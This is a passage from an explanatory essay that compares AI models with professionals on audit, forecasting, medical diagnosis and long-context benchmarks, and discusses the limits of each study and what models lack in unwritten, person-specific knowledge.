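Selection therefore makes a benchmark a poor measure of ordinary work. A low score can understate what AI does on a typical close, because few real closes contain so many traps. But because the tasks came to reward attention to planted details, a large lead over people can also overstate AI's advantage in the job. Barton expects benchmarks to keep moving in this direction. Some tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and no single person could complete them without similar time and help.

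Tests with fewer traps show reliability more clearly. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests agents on 45 common audit tasks, with eight attempts at each. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It met every requirement in 69% of its attempts and passed all eight attempts on 44% of the tasks. If every attempt had an independent 69% chance of success, it would have passed all eight on only about 5% of the tasks (0.69⁸). Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, so an audit firm could check about 20 of the 45 lightly and the rest closely.

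### Forecasting against professionals

In law and accounting, a model may have seen similar questions in its training data. Forecasting rules this out, because each question is new and its answer doesn't exist yet when the forecaster commits to a probability. The forecasting website Metaculus holds regular tournaments in which developers enter bots, which are models with scaffolds that search for news and produce forecasts. Typical questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

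A team of ten professional forecasters, hand-picked by Metaculus, answers some of the same questions as the bots. The two teams are compared using a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave 57.3% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots' score is about −20. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

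*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's scores since 2024. The third column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Equivalent of the professionals' 70% | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
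| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

The summer gap is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 94% of seasons. The questions change every season, which may be why the bots seemed to get worse in early 2025 while models were improving. But different questions can't easily explain why the gap went from −20 to roughly zero within about a year.

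The comparison may somewhat overstate the bots' skill. In the spring, the professionals faced the top ten of 173 bots. With so many entrants, luck probably helped some of the ten, and it would also have raised their scores against the professionals to the extent that the ranking included the questions the professionals answered. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot.

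The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to both people and machines. Metaculus's own bots finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd in the three Cups from summer 2025 to spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Each finish was in the top 6% of all entrants, but in the middle or lower among people who answered most of the questions. Better bots have since entered. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was first, two people were second and third, and two more bots followed, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

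Another benchmark supports the same conclusion, but its human baseline is outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have an exceptional forecasting record. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the organisation behind the Superforecasters, objects that those people made their forecasts in 2024 and that the institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's models. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals answer new questions alongside the bots.

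### Someone has already written the question

The results in law and accounting fit the narrow claim easily, because students' questions and month-end closes are common tasks. The forecasting results are harder to reconcile with it, because bots have matched professionals even though every question is different and no answer key exists in advance. Broad knowledge and reasoning seem to have made up for the lack of repeated examples, as the wide claim predicts.

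However, in all three tests, someone had already turned a situation into a question. A professor wrote down the facts about Alan's car. Accounting experts made sure the folder contained everything needed for the close. Metaculus set the date and the criteria for a yes, and the evidence was mostly public. Each answer was also short enough that the two sides could be compared by a judge, with a rubric or against the actual event.

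An adviser working on the family firm's tax plan might want to forecast whether the son-in-law will still be in the business in five years. No newspaper covers the quarrel, so a bot that searches the web would have little to go on beyond how often such arrangements last. An adviser who has met with both men might do better. The adviser also has to realise that the question needs asking, and none of these tests scored that.

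## Tests against physicians on medical cases

Some tests on medical cases score whether the solver asks the right questions. Patients seldom bring a summary of the relevant facts, so a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Researchers have moved closer to these conditions in steps, from exam questions to written cases, then to cases that give out information one answer at a time, open conversations and real hospital records.

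### Exam questions and written cases

Multiple-choice exams of medical knowledge supply every fact the solver needs and list the right answer among the options. Models now pass these exams so easily that the scores don't separate good models from better ones. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, says in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that real practice is different: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

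In a written case, the solver reads about a patient's symptoms, history and test results and has to name the disease without a list of answers to choose from. Since the 1950s, researchers have taken such cases from a New England Journal of Medicine series that publishes difficult hospital cases with their final diagnoses. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave 143 of them to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%.

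Other written cases test decisions about what to do next for the patient. On five of these, o1-preview had a median score of 89%. An earlier trial gave the same cases to 92 doctors in internal medicine, emergency medicine and primary care. The 46 using conventional reference sources had a median of 34%, and the 46 who could also consult GPT-4 had 41%. Five cases is a small sample, but o1-preview's estimated lead over the doctors without GPT-4 was 48 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

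A model may have read published cases and their answers during training, so Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after the end of its training data. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, those percentages fit 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones, and with so few newer cases the study could have missed a real drop of 20 points. Six other cases are a better check because they have never been published. On those, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. With only six cases, this lead fell just short of statistical significance.

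### Cases that unfold one answer at a time

For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 of the journal's cases into dialogues. The solver starts with a description of two or three sentences, such as one of a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and low blood oxygen. The solver can then ask questions and order tests before giving a single, final diagnosis.

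A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals only what the solver asks for. If the solver orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Doctors checked 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model marks the solver's final diagnosis correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

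Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work. In the 2025 results below, the model is OpenAI's o3.

| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
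| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had secretly drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795. This is a small example of AI finding unwritten context by asking. But the gatekeeper always answers truthfully, and a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitizer.

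The doctors had two handicaps. They couldn't use search engines or other online sources, because the published answers are easy to find. They were also all generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, while a journal case would normally go to a specialist.

The later version of Microsoft's study, published in Science in October 2026, tested doctors with and without textbooks and online references. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the cases, while doctors solved 36% with references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Access to references narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points.

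The lack of specialists in the comparison remains a problem. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the study didn't test specialists working together on difficult cases. Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. The right comparison depends on the patient. Someone in a remote clinic may only ever see a generalist, but in a city hospital the 83% mostly shows that AI beats generalists on cases they would refer to someone else.

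Primary care is a fairer test for generalist doctors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with eight Polish doctors (five specialists and three trainees) in family or internal medicine. The 150 consultations were fictional and in Polish, and each doctor or model had to question the patient before proposing a diagnosis, further tests and a first treatment. Other doctors rated the proposed tests and treatments.

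| Solver | Correct first diagnosis | Choice of tests (0–100) | First treatment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

The makers of Doctorina, a commercial system that puts a medical scaffold around language models, ran the study. They have an obvious interest in their own result in the top row, but less in the results of their competitors, which also beat the doctors at diagnosis. The patients were invented, so their cases can't be in any journal archive, but they may follow the textbook more closely than real patients do.

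Google has tested its medical system, AMIE, with actors who play patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists three of these tests, all against primary care doctors. In 159 scenarios, AMIE's first diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for 20 doctors. A later version, which could also interpret skin photographs and ECGs, included the right diagnosis in its top three 80% of the time, compared with 68% for 19 doctors. In 100 scenarios with repeat visits, AMIE made an appropriate plan at the first visit 95% of the time, compared with 72% for 21 doctors.

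All of these consultations took place by text chat, which was unfamiliar to the doctors, and AMIE ran on models that are now old. AMIE no longer had a clear lead with real patients in a primary care clinic, where *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found its diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to the doctors'. However, AMIE had only the text chat to work from, without the patients' records.

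### Open conversations scored by rubric

Many health questions don't ask for a diagnosis. Someone may want to know whether a symptom can wait until Monday, or a doctor may want a letter to a patient's insurer. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) covers this kind of work with 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build it. Its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. For example, an answer about chest pain might earn points for telling the person to call an ambulance.

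Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5, according to OpenAI. On a subset of 1,000 hard conversations, they rose from 0.0% to 46.2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors writing without AI scored lowest in the first tests, in September 2024, but could still improve a model's answers by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and it agreed with doctors' judgments about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

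HealthBench Professional, from 2026, is the best recent comparison. Its 525 tasks come from conversations between clinicians and AI, and the doctors who answered the tasks had unlimited time and web access.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

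These scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Without the clinical scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored only about four points above the doctors, a much smaller lead than on diagnosis, and Gemini was level with them. About a third of the tasks came from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would in a random sample, so the scores probably understate the models' lead on ordinary questions.

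The rubrics may bias the results in the opposite direction, because they award points for completeness and a busy doctor may leave out things that seem obvious. OpenAI also made the benchmark and the product that ranked first.

### Real hospital records

Brodeur and colleagues also used records that no model could have read in training. They picked 76 patients at random from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave o1, the finished version of o1-preview, the text of each record as it stood at three moments. Two attending physicians (fully trained doctors) worked from the same text. Two others graded the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing whether o1 or a physician had made them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and from each physician included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

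| Moment | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 was right about nine more patients than the better doctor when they arrived, and about two more when they were admitted. The test used notes on real patients, with their usual gaps and clutter, which removes much of the worry that the cases were memorised or tidied up. However, the comparison included only two doctors, and neither saw the patients. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs immediate treatment and where to send them, which doesn't always require the exact diagnosis.

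A larger study in the Nature Medicine table, by Ferber and colleagues, used past emergency records and covered only eight diagnoses. Their agent, which used GPT-4o and o1-preview, diagnosed 87.8% of patients correctly, compared with 78.1% for ten hospital doctors. The agent requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the doctors requested 38.3%.

Agents still struggle to carry out the work that follows from a diagnosis. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent must find the facts in a records system, decide what to do, enter the orders and write the notes, which takes 27 actions on average. The best agent completed 46% of the tasks, and agents reliably solved no more than 28% over repeated attempts. If one wrong action makes the agent fail a task, an agent that gets each action right 97% of the time would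 complete about 44% of tasks (0.97²⁷), so a low score is compatible with good medical judgement at each step.

### Rare diseases and common ones

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether MAI-DxO was good at diagnosing rare diseases but not common ones. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

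Scores on difficult published cases don't measure false alarms, which matter because most patients don't have a rare disease. Suppose ten out of 1,000 tired patients have one, and a system recognises 83% of those cases but also names a rare disease in 5% of the other patients. It would correctly flag about eight patients and wrongly flag about fifty, so only about one in seven of its alarms would be real.

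The 2026 version of Microsoft's study added typical emergency cases, and Nkansah and colleagues sorted their invented consultations by complexity. The table shows both sets of results, and the AI in its last three rows is Doctorina.

| Cases | AI | Doctors | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| Microsoft: typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |
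| Polish consultations: 97 least complex | 83.5% | 63.9% | 20 |
| Polish consultations: 38 of middling complexity | 78.9% | 47.4% | 32 |
| Polish consultations: 15 most complex | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43 |

The AI systems did about equally well on easy and difficult cases, while the doctors did much worse on the difficult ones. This is roughly the opposite of what the narrow claim implies, which is that models lose ground as cases become unusual. The trend in the Polish study could be due to chance, because its most complex group had only 15 consultations. The Microsoft figures don't depend on that group, and the emergency cases also show that MAI-DxO isn't limited to rare conditions.

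Defenders of the narrow claim can reasonably reply that a rare disease a family doctor may see once in a career has been described many times in medical journals, so a task that is niche for the doctor may be common in the model's training text. Every case in the journal also has a known diagnosis, so the tests leave out patients whose illness nobody ever identified, for whom examples would actually be missing.

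### What the solver doesn't know yet

In the Boston emergency cases, o1's lead over the doctors was largest on arrival, when the record contained the least information, although o1 itself was weaker then than later. This is compatible with a study by Rao and colleagues at Harvard. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models in that study were accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of possibilities that a doctor draws up along the way.

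*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can get the information that a sparse record leaves out. It covers 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians, with another model playing the patient. A model passes a case only if it makes the right diagnosis, uses every required clinical tool, respects the case's restrictions on its actions, and asks about every topic on a hidden list. A topic doesn't count if the patient brings it up unprompted.

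| Model | Right diagnosis | All required tools used | Required topics raised | Whole case passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 83.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% | 22.2% |

The median case has four required topics and five required tools. A solver who remembered each item 90% of the time would complete all nine in only 39% of cases, so a solver can have a low pass rate without being grossly careless. Fang and colleagues report no score for doctors on the same cases. The doctors in Ferber's study requested fewer than four in ten of the relevant procedures, so doctors might fail many of these cases too.

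The models differ greatly in how well they gather information. Fang and colleagues gave some models a summary of the patient's complaint and history instead of a conversation. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate when it could question the patient and order tests than when it had the summary, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 34.5 points less accurate. A good score on written cases is therefore weak evidence that a model can run a consultation.

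Most of these tests also describe the patient only in text. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors also use images and sounds, including how distressed a patient sounds. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), an agent treated simulated emergency patients using text, audio and images in real time. It stabilised them, but the study covered only four scenarios.

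### Right diagnoses and harmful plans

A diagnosis score gives every missed diagnosis the same weight, whether the patient loses a week or dies as a result. Brodeur and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at diagnoses that doctors must not miss because delay would be dangerous. In a set of teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than doctors or the older GPT-4, so its advantage was least certain for the most dangerous misses.

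*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measures the harm that AI medical advice could cause, using cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Experts rated the benefit and harm of thousands of possible steps, and the study used these ratings to assess the recommendations of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test. An omission is harder for a reviewing doctor to catch than a wrong drug, because nothing in the plan looks wrong. If omissions are this common, checking a plan takes nearly as much expertise as writing one, which makes review more expensive.

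Models are also less reliable than their average scores suggest. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that their HealthBench scores fell by a third in the worst case and that they handled emergencies unreliably.

In the Polish study, reviewers rated the first treatment as poor or very poor in 26.3% of cases for the doctors, 20.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.3% for Claude Opus 5. The best models' lead therefore looks larger when bad plans are counted. Diagnosis scores were a poor substitute for treatment scores, because the correlation between a correct first diagnosis and a good treatment score was below 0.3 for every solver. Doctorina diagnosed 23 cases correctly but fell short of a good plan, and in 14 others it got the diagnosis wrong but still proposed good tests and treatment.

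### Care that depends on judgement

Models have done better than doctors in most comparisons of treatment plans, although The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Models beat doctors on the five cases about next steps, AMIE beat them in the scenarios with actors, and the strongest models beat them in the Polish consultations. Acemoglu gave diagnosing and treating a persistent cough as an example of work that AI would struggle to do better than people. Frontier models now outperform generalists on simulated work of that kind, but nobody has compared them with the best specialists, whose writing the models may be imitating.

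However, these tests score a plan by whether experts approve of it. This works when experts largely agree, but they often don't in care that depends heavily on judgement. One test allows for this disagreement by scoring each answer by how many experts on a panel gave it. Its questions are about how a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. According to the Nature Medicine comment, a system with near-perfect exam scores may still do poorly on this test.

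The choice of treatment sometimes depends more on the patient than on the disease. Suppose an 85-year-old man has a slow-growing cancer, and an operation might give him two more years or take away his independence. The better plan depends on which matters more to him. A model could ask him, as MAI-DxO asked about the hand sanitizer, but he may not know until he has talked it over. A doctor who has treated him for twenty years may already know.

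## Long inputs and unwritten knowledge

A model that advises the 85-year-old man hasn't known him for twenty years. It can use what it learned in training, what is in its context window, and notes or files it can reopen. Training gives it broad knowledge of medicine, law and design, stored in billions of numbers that normally stay fixed after release. The context window holds the current request, the documents that came with it and whatever the model has written since. When the session ends, the model loses all of that unless the model or a person saves it to a file.

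Any information about this patient therefore has to reach the model through its context window. Several models have windows of at least a million tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or seven or eight novels. The size of the window now matters less than how well a model uses that much text and how much of what the doctor knows ever becomes text.

### How attention reads a long input

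A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time it writes a new token, it scores every earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and mixes the information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. Engineers call this attention. In the simplest case, one relevant token scores s points above n other tokens, which all score the same. Its share is then

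e^s / (e^s + n)

where e is about 2.718. Every token added to the input takes a little of the share away from the relevant one.

| Invented figures | 1,000 other tokens | 100,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong match (12 points ahead) | 99% | 62% |
| Weak match (7 points ahead) | 52% | 1% |

A passage that answers a question in different words tends to be a weaker match than one that repeats the question's words, so a model starts to miss it sooner as the input grows.

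Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and across successive layers, and training can sharpen the scores, so accuracy doesn't have to fall this steeply. Some newer models also limit how many tokens compete. The model described in Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* has a component that selects 2,048 tokens for each step and ignores the rest. The weak match in the table would keep a share of about 35%, however long the input, if the component selected it, and zero if it didn't.

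### Needles and haystacks

In the oldest test of long inputs, a model must answer a question about one sentence (the "needle") hidden in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack"). The newest models of 2025 already scored close to 100%. But the question usually repeats words from the needle, so the test mostly measures word matching.

NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes that help. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is the statement that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The table shows how the accuracy of two small open models changed with input length in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), along with their results on a second question-answering test.

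| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, second test | 86.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, second test | 85.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Both models lost more than half of their NoLiMa score but only about a tenth of their score on the other test. Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher on NoLiMa with the paper's method, which changes how the model handles word positions depending on the question, but its score still fell by about half, from 56.5% at 4,000 tokens to 29.1% at 32,000. These models are far smaller than frontier models, so the table shows the pattern of the weakness but not how large it is in frontier models today.

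Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 larger models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma kept the question and the needle (the passage containing the answer) the same and varied only the amount of irrelevant text around them, testing eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. The stronger models could answer even loosely worded questions when the input was short, so their failures on long inputs came from the length. Accuracy fell faster as inputs grew when the question and needle were less similar. NoLiMa can't cleanly isolate this effect because 72.4% of its questions also require outside knowledge.

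Chroma also added distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. When the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor, and another gave advice from the classmate that the writer no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models tended to give a confident wrong one. Chroma makes retrieval software, which would be less useful if models read long inputs perfectly, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

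Professional files are full of distractors. A lawyer's folder may contain five drafts of one contract, with nearly identical clauses and only one version in force. *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages a search tool picked for similarity to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did.

Researchers disagree about whether long inputs mainly stop models from finding the right passage or from using it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the first view. It uses NoLiMa-style inputs of up to a million characters and makes models cite the sentence behind each answer, which exposes lucky guesses. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) takes the second view. Either way, giving the model less to read helps. On another test in *UNREAL*, models did better with selected passages than with the full text, however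 much text the researchers selected. An agent that opens only the relevant files may therefore do better than one that loads the whole folder.

### Which weaknesses have closed

Models now have little trouble finding a fact in a long input when the question shares its wording. The fact's position also matters little now, at least in simple retrieval, where Chroma found no notable difference between the eleven positions it tested.

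Models have improved quickly at harder retrieval in 2026. In one test, MRCR, a model must find a particular item in a long conversation full of similar requests, such as the third of several similar emails. Tencent's Hy3 scored 42.9% on it in the April preview and 75.1% in the final July version, according to 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), a Chinese press report. Tencent kept the architecture and changed only the training, using better and more varied data and more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success). At least some of the weakness therefore came from the model's earlier training, not from attention itself.

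The newest scores are higher again. In November, Tencent's Hy4 scored 88.86 points for very long inputs on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 77.80, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). Both scored more than 33 points higher than their previous versions.

Informal trials can make a model look better than it is. For 光子星球's *腾讯混元Hy4 preview首发实测* (2026), journalists gave the preview of Hy4 the *Three-Body Problem* trilogy and a company's annual report, about 930,000 tokens in total, and asked where the character Luo Ji mentions the "dark forest". After nine minutes the model listed eight passages and the chapter of each. But the question contained the phrase to look for, and the novels are so famous that they were probably in the model's training data. The same preview scored only about 48 on SuperCLUE's test.

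### Learning new rules from a document

Most expert work involves more than finding a passage. A lawyer who reads an unfamiliar statute has to apply it, along with its exceptions, to a client's facts. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 collections of material that models can't have learned in training. Experts invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country. For the rest, they altered real documents or chose very new and obscure ones. The material contains everything a model needs for the 1,899 tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of them without it.

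| Model | Reported | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | 23.7% |
| Hy3 | July 2026 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 24.8% |

The July scores come from Tencent's own comparison, which 字母榜 reports. Tencent also helped create the benchmark. The best score rose by about one point in five months, while scores on long retrieval jumped.

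The scores understate how well the models read, because an answer must meet every rubric item and the average task has 16.6 of them. A model that met each item 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about 25% of such tasks. Dou and colleagues report results for ten models but none for people, although they describe learning from context as something people do naturally. A tired lawyer might also miss one item in twelve.

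In one example of such a miss, the model works from the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its safe alternative left out the airspace request that the manual makes mandatory and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four requirements.

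Missing information can't explain many of these failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the supplied text, most of them to explicit statements, but twelve methods meant to help models use the text gave limited gains over supplying all of it. Scores also fell as inputs got longer, by more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between the shortest and longest inputs. However, longer inputs may simply contain harder tasks, which this study's design, unlike Chroma's, didn't rule out.

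The two kinds of legal task are the most relevant to expert work. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding a provision and applying it, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did much worse at giving legal advice, which required them to work out who the parties were, weigh the evidence and reach a judgement. Qwen 3 Max's scores on the two kinds of task differed by more than 25 points. The narrow claim predicts such a gap, although both scores are low.

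Real context is often messier than a manual. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion benchmark of 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activity. Hy3 scored 17.0% on it, almost seven points below its score on the original benchmark. Any written trace of the founder's distrust of his son-in-law would probably be in material like this.

### What experts know but haven't written down

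Much of what experts know isn't in any document. Not all of it is tacit in Polanyi's sense, and a model would have to learn the different kinds in different ways. Some of it is skill that nobody can explain but that shows in many recorded examples. Some is plain fact that nobody has bothered to write down, and some comes only from dealing with particular people over time.

| | Skill that shows in recorded examples | Facts nobody has written down | Knowledge of particular people |
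|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Telling a clear explanation of a contract rule from a muddled one | The client won't sue one supplier, because his cousin owns it | How long the opposing lawyer bluffs before she settles |
| Medicine | Seeing which faint shadow on a mammogram matters | The patient stopped taking a tablet because it made her dizzy | This man says he is "fine" when he is in severe pain |
| Design | Judging whether a web page looks cluttered | The client's printer smudges thin lines | What a client who asks for "something bold" will accept |

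Models can learn the skills in the left-hand column from examples, which probably explains why law professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues'. Tencent's own software engineers, game developers and financial analysts helped build training data for Hy4, based on the work they ship. Tencent reports that this improved the model's "visual taste" in web pages, among other gains. In a blind test, 163 of its experts slightly preferred the Hy4 preview's engineering work to that of two rival models. This supports the idea that models can learn taste from examples, but Tencent chose the judges and compared the model only with other models. In customer support, AI has also passed on the unwritten habits of skilled staff to newer colleagues.

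Models have few examples of some skills to learn from. There are hardly any full records, for instance, of how an adviser talked a family through a succession, because those conversations are private and mostly spoken.

A model can get unwritten facts without training, but it has to think to ask for them, as the best models in *KlinikeBench* usually did.

Knowledge of particular people is harder to pass on, because those who have it may not notice they are using it. A doctor could write "plays down his pain" in a patient's notes without realising that she also listens for a pause before he answers. Emails, rejected drafts and recorded meetings contain some of this knowledge, but little about any one person. A newly hired expert lacks it too, so a model without it can match a new lawyer and still be a poor replacement for one who has acted for the client for ten years.

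### Can models learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks AI hasn't replaced more office workers mainly because models don't learn on the job. After spending over a hundred hours building AI tools for his show, he rated the models five out of ten at cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips, and he still paid people to do that work. His editors had become very good because they noticed small things and adjusted. A model starts each session with the same abilities, however many corrections it received in the last one.

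He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing better instructions for the next one. No set of instructions would be good enough. He therefore thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could learn his preferences over six months as well as a person would.

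Patel's critics propose three remedies, one of which is to keep more text in the context window. His own experience supports this. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first four paragraphs were bad and he rewrote each one, after which its suggestions became good. A few corrections had taught the model his taste, but it lost them when the session ended. If a draft and his rewrite come to 8,000 tokens per essay, a million-token window would hold 125 essays. Rereading them needn't cost much either. 光子星球 lists Hy4 preview's price as 6 yuan per million input tokens, but 0.3 yuan for text the system has already stored.

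A context window can't hold everything an employee takes in over a career, however. Someone who reads, writes and hears 10,000 words a day would fill it in 75 working days. The CL-bench results also suggest that a model given every past correction would still overlook some of them.

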